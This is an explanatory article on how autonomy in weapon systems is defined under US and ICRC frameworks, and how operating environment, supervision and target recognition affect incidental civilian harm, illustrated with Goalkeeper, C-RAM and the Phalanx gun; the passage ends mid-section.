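# Degrees of autonomy in deployed weapon systems, and how the operating environment shapes incidental harm

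## What counts as an autonomous weapon and as incidental harm

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons since the 1980s as automatic defences against missiles and rockets. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted at least 30 countries using them.

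*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, describes how militaries currently use autonomous weapons. They typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, and use most of them only where civilians are absent or barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

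That pattern involves three separate facts: whether the weapon moves, who or what is around it, and whether a person can stop it. For example, a mine stays in place but nobody can call it off, while a gun on a warship crosses oceans under constant human watch. People arguing about autonomous weapons often use one of these facts as a proxy for another, partly because the terms are imprecise.

### One engagement, step by step

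An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. A person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, track it, select it as the target, fire, and then assess whether the strike worked. Engineers can automate each step separately, so it makes little sense to call a weapon autonomous without specifying which steps the machine performs.

The Royal Air Force has flown the Reaper drone over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from ground stations in Britain and Nevada. Such drones commonly have automated functions for take-off and landing, or for holding height and speed, but the crew watches the video, identifies and selects targets, and releases the weapons. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), British officials coined the term "remotely piloted" in 2011 to stress that people take part in every critical decision of a mission. The ministry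 also points out that distance and automation are different properties, as a highly automated machine can stand next to its operator.

The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile for targets beyond the pilot's sight, guides itself but does not choose its target, which is fixed before launch. Boulanin explains that after launch, the missile's control system combines sensor readings with a mathematical model of the world, computes the quickest and most energy-efficient approach, and tracks the target until it can strike.

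The Dutch Goalkeeper counts as an autonomous weapon. It is a close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher that destroys incoming missiles, shells or aircraft. Its radar detects an approaching object, and a computer compares the readings with a target profile, the set of sensor readings (speed, shape, radar signal) that the weapon treats as a target. If they match, the computer aims and fires. A sailor has switched the gun on and can switch it off, but nobody has selected that particular missile.

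| Step | Remotely piloted drone (Reaper) | Homing missile (Meteor) | Automatic defensive gun (Goalkeeper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew, through the drone's sensors | Aircrew, with their aircraft's sensors | Machine |
| Identify | Crew | Aircrew, with their aircraft's sensors | Machine |
| Track | Crew, with help from software | Machine, after launch | Machine |
| Select | Crew | Aircrew | Machine |
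| Fire | Crew | Aircrew launch; machine guides the missile in | Machine, unless the operator stops it |
| Assess | Crew | Aircrew | Machine, with the operator watching |

### Definitions that turn on who selects the target

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) puts its main dividing line at the fourth row of that table. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a system may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in at the end, provided that the operator still chooses the targets. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems in this class, although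 people usually treat them as a third level. Their design lets the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions.

Much depends on the phrase "specific target group". The department means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and not a general class or a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary written after the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, describes a hard case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's choice of target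 does rather little to restrict what the drones attack.

Some homing missiles raise a similar difficulty because they lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and detects whatever is within its field of search. The department still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets will be in that field at that moment. The classification therefore depends partly on the operating environment, which is the place and period in which a weapon is active, including the people, objects, signals and terrain there. The same tactics offer much less assurance in a busy strait than in an empty stretch of sea, where the missile will probably find the ship its crew selected.

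Academic writers more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's input at some stage of the task. With a human on the loop, it works independently while a person oversees it and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" most nearly to the operator-supervised class.

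The "loop" terms match the US categories only roughly. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft was in the loop but may be unable to call the missile back. The missile is still semi-autonomous under the US definition because a person chose the target. "On the loop" sets no standard for how quickly the person must be able to intervene, whereas the US definition of a supervised weapon requires a design that lets the person intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US category of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones, which "out of the loop" excludes.

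The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by function rather than by level of autonomy. It counts a weapon as autonomous if the machine selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. It calls these two functions critical, as distinct from others such as navigation. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), prepared for a United Nations meeting on the subject, divided the first into searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target, and the second into using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC's later position paper adds that, after activation, sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound trigger the strike when they match a generalised target profile. The weapon's users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

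The American and ICRC tests classify most weapons the same way. Both treat a missile that homes on a target a person has already chosen as less than autonomous. But they differ on mines. The ICRC regards a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because weight on a pressure plate is a sensor reading, while the US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive.

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under either the ICRC or the American definition. The ICRC calls such programs decision support systems and treats them separately because they inform a person, who then decides whether to attack. Under the American definition, a weapon that cues targets to its operator is semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects the target. Under these definitions, even someone who approves a bad recommendation in a few seconds has selected the target. Such software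 may still be harmful. The ICRC lists the rapid integration of artificial intelligence into targeting among the trends that could erode existing limits, and Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires.

### Automated or autonomous

Some governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly, separating them from "automated" ones. In its 2017 doctrine, the UK Ministry of Defence described an automated system as one that follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, though its individual actions might not be.

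By that definition, Goalkeeper is only automated, even though it picks its own targets. The ministry could therefore say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It could also say that such systems did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, if ever.

A narrow definition has some merit. Its supporters want a term that singles out the weapons of greatest concern, and few people worry about a ship's last-resort defensive gun. But the British version was hard to defend. Watts objected in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, that it set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and differed from many other states' definitions. In its briefing *Shifting definitions* (2018), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed early signs of flexibility and credited pressure from civil society and members of parliament. The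 ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, reports that a later government policy paper dropped the wording about higher-level intent. That paper describes systems as unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

There is also a technical objection to separating automated from autonomous systems. Boulanin found experts divided over whether the two differ in kind or only in degree, and found that it is difficult in practice to measure which category a given system belongs to. His examples of control software show that a weapon's sophistication has little to do with whether it selects its own targets. A landmine follows a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. The Meteor missile's software compares the consequences of alternative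 routes before it acts, but a person still chooses the target, which nobody does for the mine. The ICRC similarly reported that many experts see no clear technical boundary between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that the core legal and ethical questions are the same for both. A broad definition also lets people learn from weapons that have been in service for decades.

### Three meanings of "more autonomous"

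Even people who agree on a definition rank weapons as more or less autonomous on at least three scales. They may call a weapon more autonomous because it performs more of the steps in an engagement, because it works under less supervision, or because it can roam a larger area or wait longer before it strikes.

The ICRC had the last of these in mind in 2016 when it wrote that certain missiles and torpedoes have "more freedom of action in time and/or space, and therefore greater autonomy". Its examples included the loitering munition, which stays over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, and the encapsulated torpedo, which lies still underwater for long periods and can attack without further orders.

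Goalkeeper ranks near the top on the number of steps performed and near the bottom on the other two scales. An operator watches it and can stop it, and it fires only at objects that come close to what it protects. The Reaper performs neither of the critical functions itself, despite its fearsome reputation as a robot and its ability to fly for hours at a great distance from its crew. The encapsulated torpedo is harder to rank. It barely moves until it attacks, so it has little freedom in space but a great deal in time. It also gets little supervision, because communicating underwater is difficult.

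A single ranking from "less" to "more" autonomous hides all of this. Most weapons now in service that select their own targets do not roam unsupervised, though such a ranking can lead people to assume that they do.

### One weapon, several labels

The same hardware can be classified differently depending on whether the classification is based on its technical abilities, the mode its operator has selected, or its owner's policy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. By some measures, their technical abilities would make them autonomous, because they can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another in a swarm. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", which corresponds to operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target,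 the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, and a drone used that way is semi-autonomous.

Modes can also change during a mission. Boulanin uses "sliding autonomy" for systems that switch between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation as the mission, the surroundings and the legal or policy limits require. A crew might keep a gun in a mode that requires approval to fire while friendly aircraft are nearby, then switch to automatic fire when a salvo of missiles appears.

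The wording of the US definitions can be confusing. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can pick its own targets but is under orders not to seems to fit both definitions. Just Security interprets the autonomous label as applying only if the weapon is both able and authorised to act alone. The department is stricter in its internal approvals, where a weapon with even a single intended autonomous mode does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption.

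When studying accidents, the mode a weapon was in at the time is usually the most useful way to classify it. If a crew member approved each shot a battery fired, the incident provides little evidence of how the battery's automatic mode behaves, however the manufacturer describes the weapon. Policy also matters, because a commander can change it overnight without changing the hardware.

### Incidental harm, mistakes and friendly fire

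Incidental harm is the legal term for the death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, caused by an attack on a military target. The main rules on it are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

That treaty does not forbid all incidental harm. Its rule of proportionality, Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack if the expected civilian loss would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the loss and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who expected excessive civilian harm breaks the rule even if none occurs, while one who had good grounds to expect no harm does not break it if civilians arrive unexpectedly. The ICRC holds that the expected loss must include reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to critical civilian infrastructure. The advantage must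 be "concrete and direct", which rules out speculative gains. Neither the loss nor the advantage has a unit of measurement, and Boulanin called it debatable whether anyone could, or should, express proportionality in terms that a computer can handle.

Under the treaty, violence against an enemy is an attack even when it is purely defensive, so a crew whose gun shoots down a missile is legally carrying out an attack. If the rounds or wreckage fall on a fishing boat, any resulting harm to the boat or its crew is incidental.

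Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, when choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage, select the one that endangers civilians least.

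An autonomous weapon complicates these duties because someone has to make the forecast before anyone knows what will trigger the strike. The ICRC holds that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Views differ on whether the "attack" begins at activation or only when the weapon selects a target, and the ICRC argues for activation. An operator's ability to stop the weapon matters legally under the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A built-in self-deactivation mechanism does not satisfy that duty by itself. The ICRC adds that, in some circumstances, the rule on choice of means may require a force to use a weapon that a person can interrupt over one that nobody can.

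Incidental harm differs from a mistaken engagement, which is an attack on something wrongly identified as a target. If a weapon correctly identifies and destroys an enemy tank but the blast kills a family in the next house, the harm is incidental and the legal question is proportionality. In an example that the ICRC uses, a weapon meant for enemy soldiers' utility trucks strikes a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. This is a mistaken engagement, and the legal questions concern the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to verify targets. Better recognition software would help prevent the mistaken engagement but not the incidental harm. American usage tends to blur this distinction, since the US Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" to include both force against the wrong object and unacceptable collateral damage around the right one.

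Friendly fire, an attack that strikes one's own or allied forces, does not count as incidental harm, because soldiers are not civilians and their deaths do not enter the proportionality calculation. Friendly-fire incidents are still evidence about how well machines recognise targets. When an automatic weapon engages an allied aircraft because the readings fit the profile of an enemy missile, the weapon has misidentified its target, and a civilian aircraft that produced the same readings would be in the same danger. Such incidents cannot establish a rate of civilian deaths, because that also depends on how many civilians come within range while the weapon is switched on.

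## Why fixed, supervised weapons are given the most autonomy

The number of civilians within range of an autonomous weapon depends largely on where armed forces switch it on. In its survey of current practice, which it reissued in March 2026, the ICRC reports that "almost all" autonomous weapons operate under real-time supervision, "the majority" operate only where civilians are absent or excluded, and "many" are fixed in place. Judging by this wording, supervision seems to be the most common of the three features and immobility the least common.

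The ICRC does not quantify these terms. It also has a reason to emphasize the pattern, because it wants states to write similar limits into law and existing restraint suggests that militaries can accept them. It does not take that restraint for granted. Armed forces have used mines far less carefully than other autonomous weapons, and militaries are becoming more interested in swarms, a wider range of targets and weapons that go out and attack.

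Older counts show the same pattern. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) listed at least 30 countries that used or were developing defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode. They found only one loitering munition in service that searched an area and picked its own targets.

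Two years later Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen assembled a dataset of 381 military systems, both armed and unarmed. Software supported some part of targeting in 154 of them. Of these, 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and they were mainly weapons that protect ships, ground installations or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Another 50 only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire, and 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed. It was unclear from public sources whether the remaining 31 could fire on their own.

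The dataset also lists automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. That figure includes semi-automatic systems, so it does not show that the technology spread from 30 countries to 89 in two years. The dataset counts models rather than weapons in the field, and it excludes guided missiles and torpedoes, some of which select among targets after launch. Both country counts are dated, but they show where delegation had become routine by the mid-2010s. They do not explain why it had.

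### Eight factors that usually change together

In 2016 the ICRC listed eight factors that affect whether people can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, then compared two weapons. One was stationary, with a single task and a limited type of target, like some existing missile and rocket defences. The other moved over a wide area and carried out several tasks. The table sets out the comparison. Its last two rows, on reliability and supervision, are inferred, because the ICRC listed these factors but did not include them in its comparison.

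| Factor | Easier to predict | Harder to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One | Several |
| Type of target | Limited | Varied |
| Environment | Simple and uncluttered | Complex and cluttered |
| Movement | Stationary | Mobile over a wide area |
| Duration | Short | Long |
| Adaptability | Functions stay the same | Weapon adjusts its own functions or goals |
| Reliability | Resists failure and hacking | Prone to malfunction or hacking |
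| Supervision | Operator can deactivate it | Nobody can deactivate it |

The ICRC suggested that a lawyer might accept the weapon in the middle column but reach a very different conclusion about the one on the right. Few people would disagree, but the two weapons differ in at least five respects, so the comparison cannot show how much any one difference matters. A stationary gun with a single task in a crowded harbour fits neither column.

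Real weapons present the same difficulty. Those that stay in one place also tend to face fast attacks and distinctive targets, operate in surroundings their crews know well, have been tested in similar conditions, and have an operator nearby. Only the familiar surroundings and the similar test conditions come from being stationary. A moving weapon can also face fast attacks and distinctive targets and have an operator nearby.

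### Speed and distinctive targets

Most of this delegation happens because people are too slow. Scharre and Horowitz explain that supervised automatic modes exist for attacks that come too fast for a person to approve every shot and still defend effectively. According to Boulanin, the British air defence missile Rapier took six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Defences on armoured vehicles have far less time. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away.

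The same reasons apply to weapons on a moving ship or tank, which face attacks just as fast. All of these weapons defend something, so the attacker determines how quickly they must respond. A force searching for a parked vehicle more often has time to wait for a person's approval, which is probably one reason militaries still require it for most such attacks.

Speed explains why a military would want an automatic weapon, but it does not make the weapon safe. Slow human reactions would be just as good an argument for an automatic gun in a city centre, so something other than speed has to make the risk tolerable.

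Fixed, supervised weapons are given the most autonomy partly because incoming missiles are easy to recognise. Air defence systems generally identify them by speed and trajectory, which Boulanin describes as simple criteria. Few harmless objects travel at the speed of a missile on a path that ends at a warship. These criteria work because the weapon is guarding a particular point, even if that point is a moving ship or tank. A munition sent out to search has no such point to guard, so it has to rely on what a target looks like or what signals it gives off.

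Appearance is a less reliable way to identify targets. In 2017 Boulanin found that recognition software could usually identify only large, well-defined military objects such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. The software on sentry guns could recognise a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian, and fixing the gun in place does not solve that problem.

Image recognition has improved since then, but better recognition would not remove all the difficulty. An incoming missile remains a military target from the time someone activates the weapon until the weapon fires, but a person's legal status can change in that time, for instance when a fighter surrenders. The ICRC doubts that a general target profile can account for such changes.

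### Familiar surroundings and relevant tests

A fixed position helps more with the background. Boulanin cites a technical review which found that recognition software worked reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, but that false detections rose significantly when the weather worsened and the background became more cluttered. A fixed sensor covers the same hills and buildings every day, so its crew can learn what is normally there and mark areas where the weapon must not fire. They can also build a fence, which is not possible along the whole route of a mobile weapon.

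However, familiar surroundings can be full of people, as they would be for an automatic gun on a rooftop in a busy city. Warships, by contrast, move constantly but have often operated in emptier surroundings than soldiers on land. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting that March, records a disagreement about autonomy at sea. One participant thought it might be easier to develop there because there is less clutter. Another replied that this was becoming less true as more civilian craft went to sea for scientific and industrial work.

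Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told the ICRC meeting that every autonomous system contains a model of the world it is meant to operate in. The model need not include every event in detail. An aircraft's autopilot can cope with a gust that nobody predicted, because its designers allowed for varying winds. But if something happens that the model does not cover at all, the system's response is unpredictable by definition, though it might be harmless.

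Engineers can test a stationary weapon at the site where it will operate, with the actual terrain and local traffic. A mobile weapon meets more varied conditions over a longer period, and the ICRC argued that this makes tests done beforehand less useful. Developers may not have enough data to compensate. Boulanin reported a shortage of images and other readings showing targets against different backgrounds and in different weather, made worse because much of this material is secret.

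This advantage has limits. A successful test at one base is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform at another, so a weapon that is stationary in use but moves between sites needs new tests. Even where the terrain stays the same, opponents may change their behavior. They can jam sensors, feed them false signals or use decoys, and their own weapons may interact with the system in ways its designers did not foresee. For these reasons, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

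### An operator close at hand

Scharre and Horowitz point to another safeguard in existing defensive weapons. The operators are usually in the same place as the machine, so if the software malfunctions or someone hacks it, they can physically override the hardware, for example by cutting the power, without relying on a radio link that may have failed.

Crews on ships and vehicles have this access as well, so it comes from people being on board or nearby rather than from the weapon being stationary. Two underwater weapons described at the ICRC meeting show that a moving weapon can be easier to control than a stationary one. Sea Hake, a heavy torpedo, trails a cable through which its operator can redirect it after launch. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American encapsulated torpedo no longer in service, was tethered to the seabed, and nobody could communicate with it once it was in place.

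Commanders' wish to keep control has also influenced which weapons are built and deployed. Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that would find and attack targets by themselves, but later cancelled them. Boulanin attributes the cancellations to technical problems and cost, but also to controversy over letting machines choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

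### Why an accurate recogniser can still be mostly wrong

A weapon's surroundings affect how often it engages something by mistake, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a recogniser detects 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common targets are, so it may not be the 99% that many people would expect.

If the recogniser examines 100,000 objects and 1 in 1,000 is a target, it detects 99 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. If half of the objects are targets, the same recogniser produces 49,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct.

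The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. If *d* is the share of targets detected, *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, and *p* the share of all objects that are targets, then:

*share of alarms that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))*

When targets are rare, the false alarm rate *f* affects the share of correct alarms much more than the detection rate *d* does. If 1 object in 1,000 is a target and the system wrongly flags 1 in 100 non-targets, only about 9% of alarms would be correct, even if the system detected every target. To raise that share to 90%, engineers would have to reduce wrong flags to about 1 in 9,000 non-targets.

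Error rates like these are plausible for image recognition of that period. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti told the ICRC meeting about an algorithm that detects a cat in 99% of pictures containing one and wrongly detects one in 2% of those without, to explain why such software comes with probabilities rather than guarantees. If only 1 picture in 1,000 contained a cat, about 5% of the algorithm's detections would be correct.

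The calculation assumes that the recogniser is equally accurate everywhere, but clutter tends to increase false detections as well as the number of things available to misidentify. It also treats each error as independent, although a fishing boat that resembles a target from one angle may go on resembling it at every look. For both reasons, the calculation understates the risk in crowded environments.

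However, a low share of correct alarms is not always dangerous. The expected number of false alarms is the number of non-targets examined multiplied by *f*, the probability that a non-target triggers an alarm. In an empty desert, a weapon might examine ten objects a year and produce one false alarm in ten years, even if no target ever appears and the share of correct alarms is therefore zero. A false alarm caused by a bird may waste only ammunition. The risk to civilians depends on how many civilian objects the weapon examines, which depends on the area it scans and for how long.

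### Area and time

Movement affects that number by increasing the area a weapon covers. For example, a fixed sensor that detects everything within 2 km covers a circle of about 12.6 km² (π × 2²). A munition that flies 200 km and scans a strip 1 km wide covers about 200 km², roughly sixteen times as much, if it does not scan the same ground twice.

If there is one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres, the fixed sensor has about six in view, while the munition flies above a hundred. With the recogniser from the previous example, the munition's flight would produce one false alarm on average, and one full scan by the fixed sensor about 0.06.

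This comparison considers the fixed weapon at a single moment, but civilians move around. If ten more vehicles enter the weapon's circle each day, about a hundred will have come into view after a little over nine days, as many as the munition passed in one flight. A fixed weapon that stays switched on for months may therefore examine far more civilian objects than a munition that searches for an hour.

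A fixed weapon can also cover a large area. The Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage targets up to 250 km away, according to Boulanin. A circle with that radius covers about 196,000 km², nearly a thousand times the area that the munition searched, and airliners from several countries could be within it.

The risk of incidental harm depends on the combination of the area a weapon covers, how long it operates and how much civilian traffic there is. Being stationary limits the area only if the weapon's range is short, and it does not limit the time. People have to limit the time separately, for example by turning the weapon off when they do not expect an attack.

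### Striking the wrong thing, or the right thing in the wrong place

These calculations cover only mistaken engagements. Incidental harm comes from blast, stray rounds or falling wreckage, and better target recognition does not prevent it. In 2017 Boulanin found that existing systems could not detect whether civilians or civilian objects were near a target.

The conditions that lead to delegation therefore protect better against mistaken engagements than against incidental harm. A distinctive target makes a mistaken engagement less likely, but it does not protect a person standing underneath when an interceptor hits an incoming rocket. That person's safety depends on the choice of ammunition and on what lies below the line of fire. The background paper in the ICRC report includes the type of force and munition, such as bullets or explosives, among the conditions of use that matter, alongside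 most of the factors in the table above.

American forces developed the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, to protect bases from attack. Its computer constantly receives information about the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses it to work out zones where the system may engage, which reduces the chance of hitting an aircraft. Bullets that miss destroy themselves to reduce the danger to people on the ground. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years, but an absence of reports is weaker evidence than an investigation of where fragments fell and whether they hurt anyone.

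A fixed position makes some of these precautions easier. Commanders can study what lies under the likely lines of fire and prohibit shots in certain directions. The crew of a moving vehicle is less able to do this, because the people nearby change from one street to the next. Boulanin reported that the US military had this concern about active protection systems, many of which use explosive rounds that could injure bystanders or friendly troops even if they stop the incoming missile.

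Holding fire can also lead to deaths, because a rocket that isn't intercepted may land on a base or a town. Scharre and Horowitz argue that automatic missile defences can be invaluable for protecting civilians. A fair comparison would weigh the harm from interception against the harm from the attack it prevented. Israel's Iron Dome makes a similar but limited comparison. It predicts where a rocket will land and uses the prediction to determine whether interception is worthwhile, so a rocket heading for open ground need not lead to another explosion overhead.

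### What an operator can prevent

Supervision is the safeguard that governments mention most readily, but supervision of individual engagements is weakest when the weapon has the most autonomy. Boulanin found that militaries generally reserve automatic fire for situations in which people would respond too slowly. If an operator had time to check each target properly, they could usually approve each shot instead of letting the weapon fire automatically.

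Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that operators may be unable to prevent an inappropriate engagement but can stop the weapon from continuing. In a hypothetical case, a gun engages a new object every five seconds, and its operator needs twelve seconds to realise something is wrong and switch it off. By then, the gun has fired at three objects. Switching it off prevents further mistakes but does not protect anyone in those three objects.

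Participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether defensive weapons leave people enough time to intervene. They were told in reply that C-RAM operates for limited periods. This is a sensible precaution because it means there are fewer occasions when something can go wrong, but it does not give the operator more time to react when something does.

Besides having little time, the operator often has to judge a distant object from the same sensor readings that the computer used. If those readings make an aircraft look like a missile, the operator may well make the same mistake as the computer. Also, an operator who switches off the gun during a real attack because of one doubtful target leaves the ship exposed to the rest of the attack.

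People also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's combat system had correctly detected that it was climbing. Boulanin concludes that supervision can itself cause problems if operators lack training or if the display is too complicated to interpret in an emergency. The ICRC says more modestly that human intervention can reduce the risk from an unpredictable weapon.

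Operators can do much more about changes that happen slowly. If a fishing fleet drifts towards a warship over an afternoon, or an airport near a battery reopens after a ceasefire, someone can narrow the area of fire, require approval for each shot or turn the weapon off. This is an advantage over a weapon that nobody can reach, and it addresses the risk to civilians who enter a fixed weapon's area over time. However, the operator needs information about civilian movements, which the weapon's own sensors may not provide.

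A moving weapon may give its operator more time than a fixed one to decide whether to stop an attack. Boulanin describes loitering munitions that, in their supervised mode, let an operator watch the target through a camera and call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. As long as the link works, the operator can have longer to look at the target than a sailor standing beside an automatic gun, even if the munition is far away.

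## Phalanx: one gun on ships and on land

Many warships carry the American Phalanx, an automatic close-in gun with six rotating barrels and its own radars. Navies began looking for such weapons after October 1967, when Egyptian boats firing Soviet-designed missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. The US Navy put the first production guns to sea in 1980. In 2005 American forces mounted Phalanx on trailers as the gun of the C-RAM system, to defend bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells. The gun and its radars stayed much the same in very different surroundings, so comparing the two uses is a rare chance to see how much surroundings affect incidental harm.

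### From radar search to the last shot

The US Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as automatic functions of Phalanx. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes the sequence in detail. The search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching missile at about 10 nautical miles. The computer then starts a track and checks that the object is getting closer, that it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and that its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust.

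Boulanin cites the same site but describes the second test more narrowly, as whether the object will hit if it keeps to its predicted path. An aircraft flying close to the ship would fail the narrow test but might pass the broad one.

The tests do not check who owns the object. Friendly military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, a method known as identification friend or foe, but Phalanx does not recognise those answers. A friendly jet flying towards the ship at a suitable speed therefore fits the target profile.

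A second radar with a narrower view locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. Recent versions fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing bullets, and the computer keeps shifting the barrels to close the gap between them. The computer counts the target as destroyed if the target vanishes from the radar, or if it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The gun then turns to the next threat. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds of continuous fire, which limits how long a malfunctioning gun could keep firing.

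### Seventeen seconds

The time available depends on the missile's speed and on when the radar first tracks it. The table's figures are based on a missile flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and on the assumption that the site's distances are in nautical miles.

| Distance from ship | What happens there | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 km | Search radar normally picks up the missile | 62 s |
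| 9.3 km | Tracking radar locks on | 31 s |
| 5 km | First track, if detection is late | 17 s |
| 3.7 km | Gun opens fire | 12 s |
| 1.5 km | Missile enters the gun's effective range | 5 s |

If the radar first tracks a missile flying at 300 m/s when it is 5 km away, the crew has about 17 seconds before impact. The gun opens fire a little over four seconds after that first track. An operator who wants to prevent a mistaken engagement has to notice the track, doubt it and intervene within those four seconds. If the missile flies three times as fast, the crew has under six seconds before impact, and the operator has less than a second and a half before the first shot.

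Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the time the computer needs to establish a track. A missile at 300 m/s travels 200 metres between sweeps of the search radar.

### What the operator can do in each mode

Crews control Phalanx from a panel in the ship's combat information centre, the room where they follow the battle, or from another panel near the gun. In standby, the gun does not engage anything. In manual mode, the computer finds and evaluates the target and recommends firing, but the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer completes the whole sequence, including firing, unless someone stops it. Under the American definitions, manual mode is semi-autonomous and automatic mode is operator-supervised.

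Manual mode leaves the gun less time to hit an incoming missile. If an operator takes five seconds to act on a recommendation that appears when the missile is 3.7 km away, about seven seconds remain. The newer Block 1B version has a thermal camera, so its operator can check a target visually as well as by radar if there is time.

A commander makes the most consequential choices earlier, when deciding which mode to use and what speed limits to set. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not expect an attack and had left Phalanx in standby. Both missiles hit and 37 sailors died. By contrast, on 30 January 2024 in the Red Sea, the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down an anti-ship missile fired by Houthi forces from Yemen, and nobody was hurt. The missile had come within a mile of the ship, or roughly five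 seconds' flight at the speed used above.

A captain who leaves the gun in standby to protect passing aircraft may lose the ship. Leaving it in automatic puts anything that resembles a missile at risk. Neither mode gives the crew much more time once a missile is close.

### The same gun beside a city

In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) write that Phalanx and similar guns draw milder objections partly because they are static. The land version is more static than a gun on a warship, but it has been stationed among far more people.

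At sea, Phalanx fires solid darts of tungsten or depleted uranium. They contain no explosive, and destroy a missile by setting off its warhead or by damaging its body so badly that the airflow tears it apart. According to NavWeaps, a typical naval round can travel about 5.5 km, although the gun is effective only to about 1.5 km. Missed rounds can therefore land anywhere within about 95 km² around the ship, about 13 times the 7 km² in which the gun is effective, though this hardly matters on an empty ocean.

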